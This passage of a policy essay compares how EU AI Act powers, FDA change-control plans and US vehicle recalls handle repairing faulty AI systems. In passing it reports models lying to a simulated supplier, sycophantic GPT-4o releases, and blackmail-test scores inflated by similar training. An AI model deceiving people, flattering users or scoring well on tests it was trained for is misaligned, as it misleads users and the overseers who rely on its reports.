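The AI provider will probably design the repair, as the manufacturer does for vehicles. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. Accepting commitments is much easier than designing a repair, but the Commission still has to judge whether they would work and what else they would change.

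There seems to be no public case of the Commission using Article 93. The Commission had held this power for only four months by early December 2026, and the Article does not require it to publish its requests. A provider may also change a model during informal talks, which would leave no formal decision.

The Commission learns about failures partly from developers, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property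 or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These reports have to cover both diagnosis and repair. They include the chain of events, the developer's response, and an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A Waymo filing contains a similar chronology. But an analysis of inputs and outputs can reveal only what triggered the failure, and the developer might never identify the part of training that taught the model the behaviour.

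Most of the faults in the earlier cases would never reach this process, because the AI Act's powers are for severe harm. A model that mentions a goblin in a metaphor has not caused a serious incident, and one that lies to a simulated supplier has harmed nobody. NHTSA, by contrast, could open an investigation after one report of a car passing a bus.

Withdrawing a model also works only if the provider still controls it. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop distributing them, but it cannot recover copies others have already downloaded.

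### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer sells the changed version. This requirement is awkward for software that improves with retraining, because each new version could need its own review. In December 2022, Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application.

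The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, first finalised in December 2024, recommends a change plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

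For example, the manufacturer of a hypothetical device that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan might require each new version to detect at least as many strokes as the old one on a reserved set of scans, and to raise no more than one extra false alarm per hundred healthy patients in any age group. The manufacturer would not release a version that failed. The FDA would never handle the training data or the weights, but it would have agreed to the test and the pass mark before anyone knew the result.

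This arrangement addresses two weaknesses in OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update. A plan of this kind would have had to cover the combined effect of the changes. OpenAI also set aside its testers' doubts because its other results looked good, which a company cannot do so easily if a regulator has fixed the pass marks in advance.

The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee and that keep the device within its intended use. Waymo could have planned for new maps, but probably not for cars that mistake waiting behind a bus for blocking it. Planning is even harder for a general-purpose assistant, because it has no single task from which to derive a complete set of tests. Its developer could at least commit in advance to tests that any repair must pass, such as a broad comparison of the old and new models' answers. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that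 keep learning after release, under which planned changes do not count as substantial modifications. It has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models.

### Who should repair, and who should approve

The earlier cases suggest a reason to leave repairs to developers. Only OpenAI had the reward scores that exposed the goblin habit's source, only Anthropic could retrain Opus 4.8 with the business training put back, and Waymo itself connected the school-bus violations to a software release. A regulator designing a repair without such records and computing power would be guessing at its side effects. Congress similarly let vehicle manufacturers choose the remedy in 1974. Waiting for approval could also have left a known fault on the road for longer than the 18 days Waymo took from deciding on the school-bus update to installing it on the last car.

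Repairing a product, judging the repair and ordering the product withdrawn require different knowledge. Public bodies have acted in line with this distinction. Neither California nor the Austin school district needed to know how Waymo's software ranks priorities to respond to its failures. California took Waymo off its freeways because of repeated incidents, before the company had a fix. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

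Whoever orders a withdrawal needs to know what will replace the product. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, Peña said the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. The figure comes from Waymo and covers driving in general, so it does not show whether the cars are safer in a closed freeway lane. Withdrawing a chatbot raises the same issue, since the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic.

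Judging a repair requires a level of access somewhere between what is needed to find a fault and what is needed to fix it. As the blackmail tests showed, a good score means little if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios, so an outside judge has to know roughly what training the repair involved. The judge also needs the system from before and after the repair, and the number of times each version encountered the situation in which it might fail. A developer can provide all of this without letting anyone else retrain the model. Outside judges would also have less reason than the developer to be lenient, or to treat a score as inconsistently as Anthropic treated Haiku 4.5's on the blackmail test.

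The tasks are not completely separate, however. Whoever judges a repair inadequate may not know whether a better one is possible, which makes it hard to choose between demanding another attempt and demanding withdrawal. NHTSA would need to know even more to use its power to order "specified action", because specifying a change to driving software comes close to designing it. It would need much of the knowledge that justified leaving the repair to Waymo.

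One compromise is to let the developer install an urgent repair immediately and have an outside body review it soon afterwards, with authority to withdraw the product if the repair fails. US vehicle law already allows most of this, but it sets no deadline for the review. NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus repair 354 days after Waymo finished installing it.
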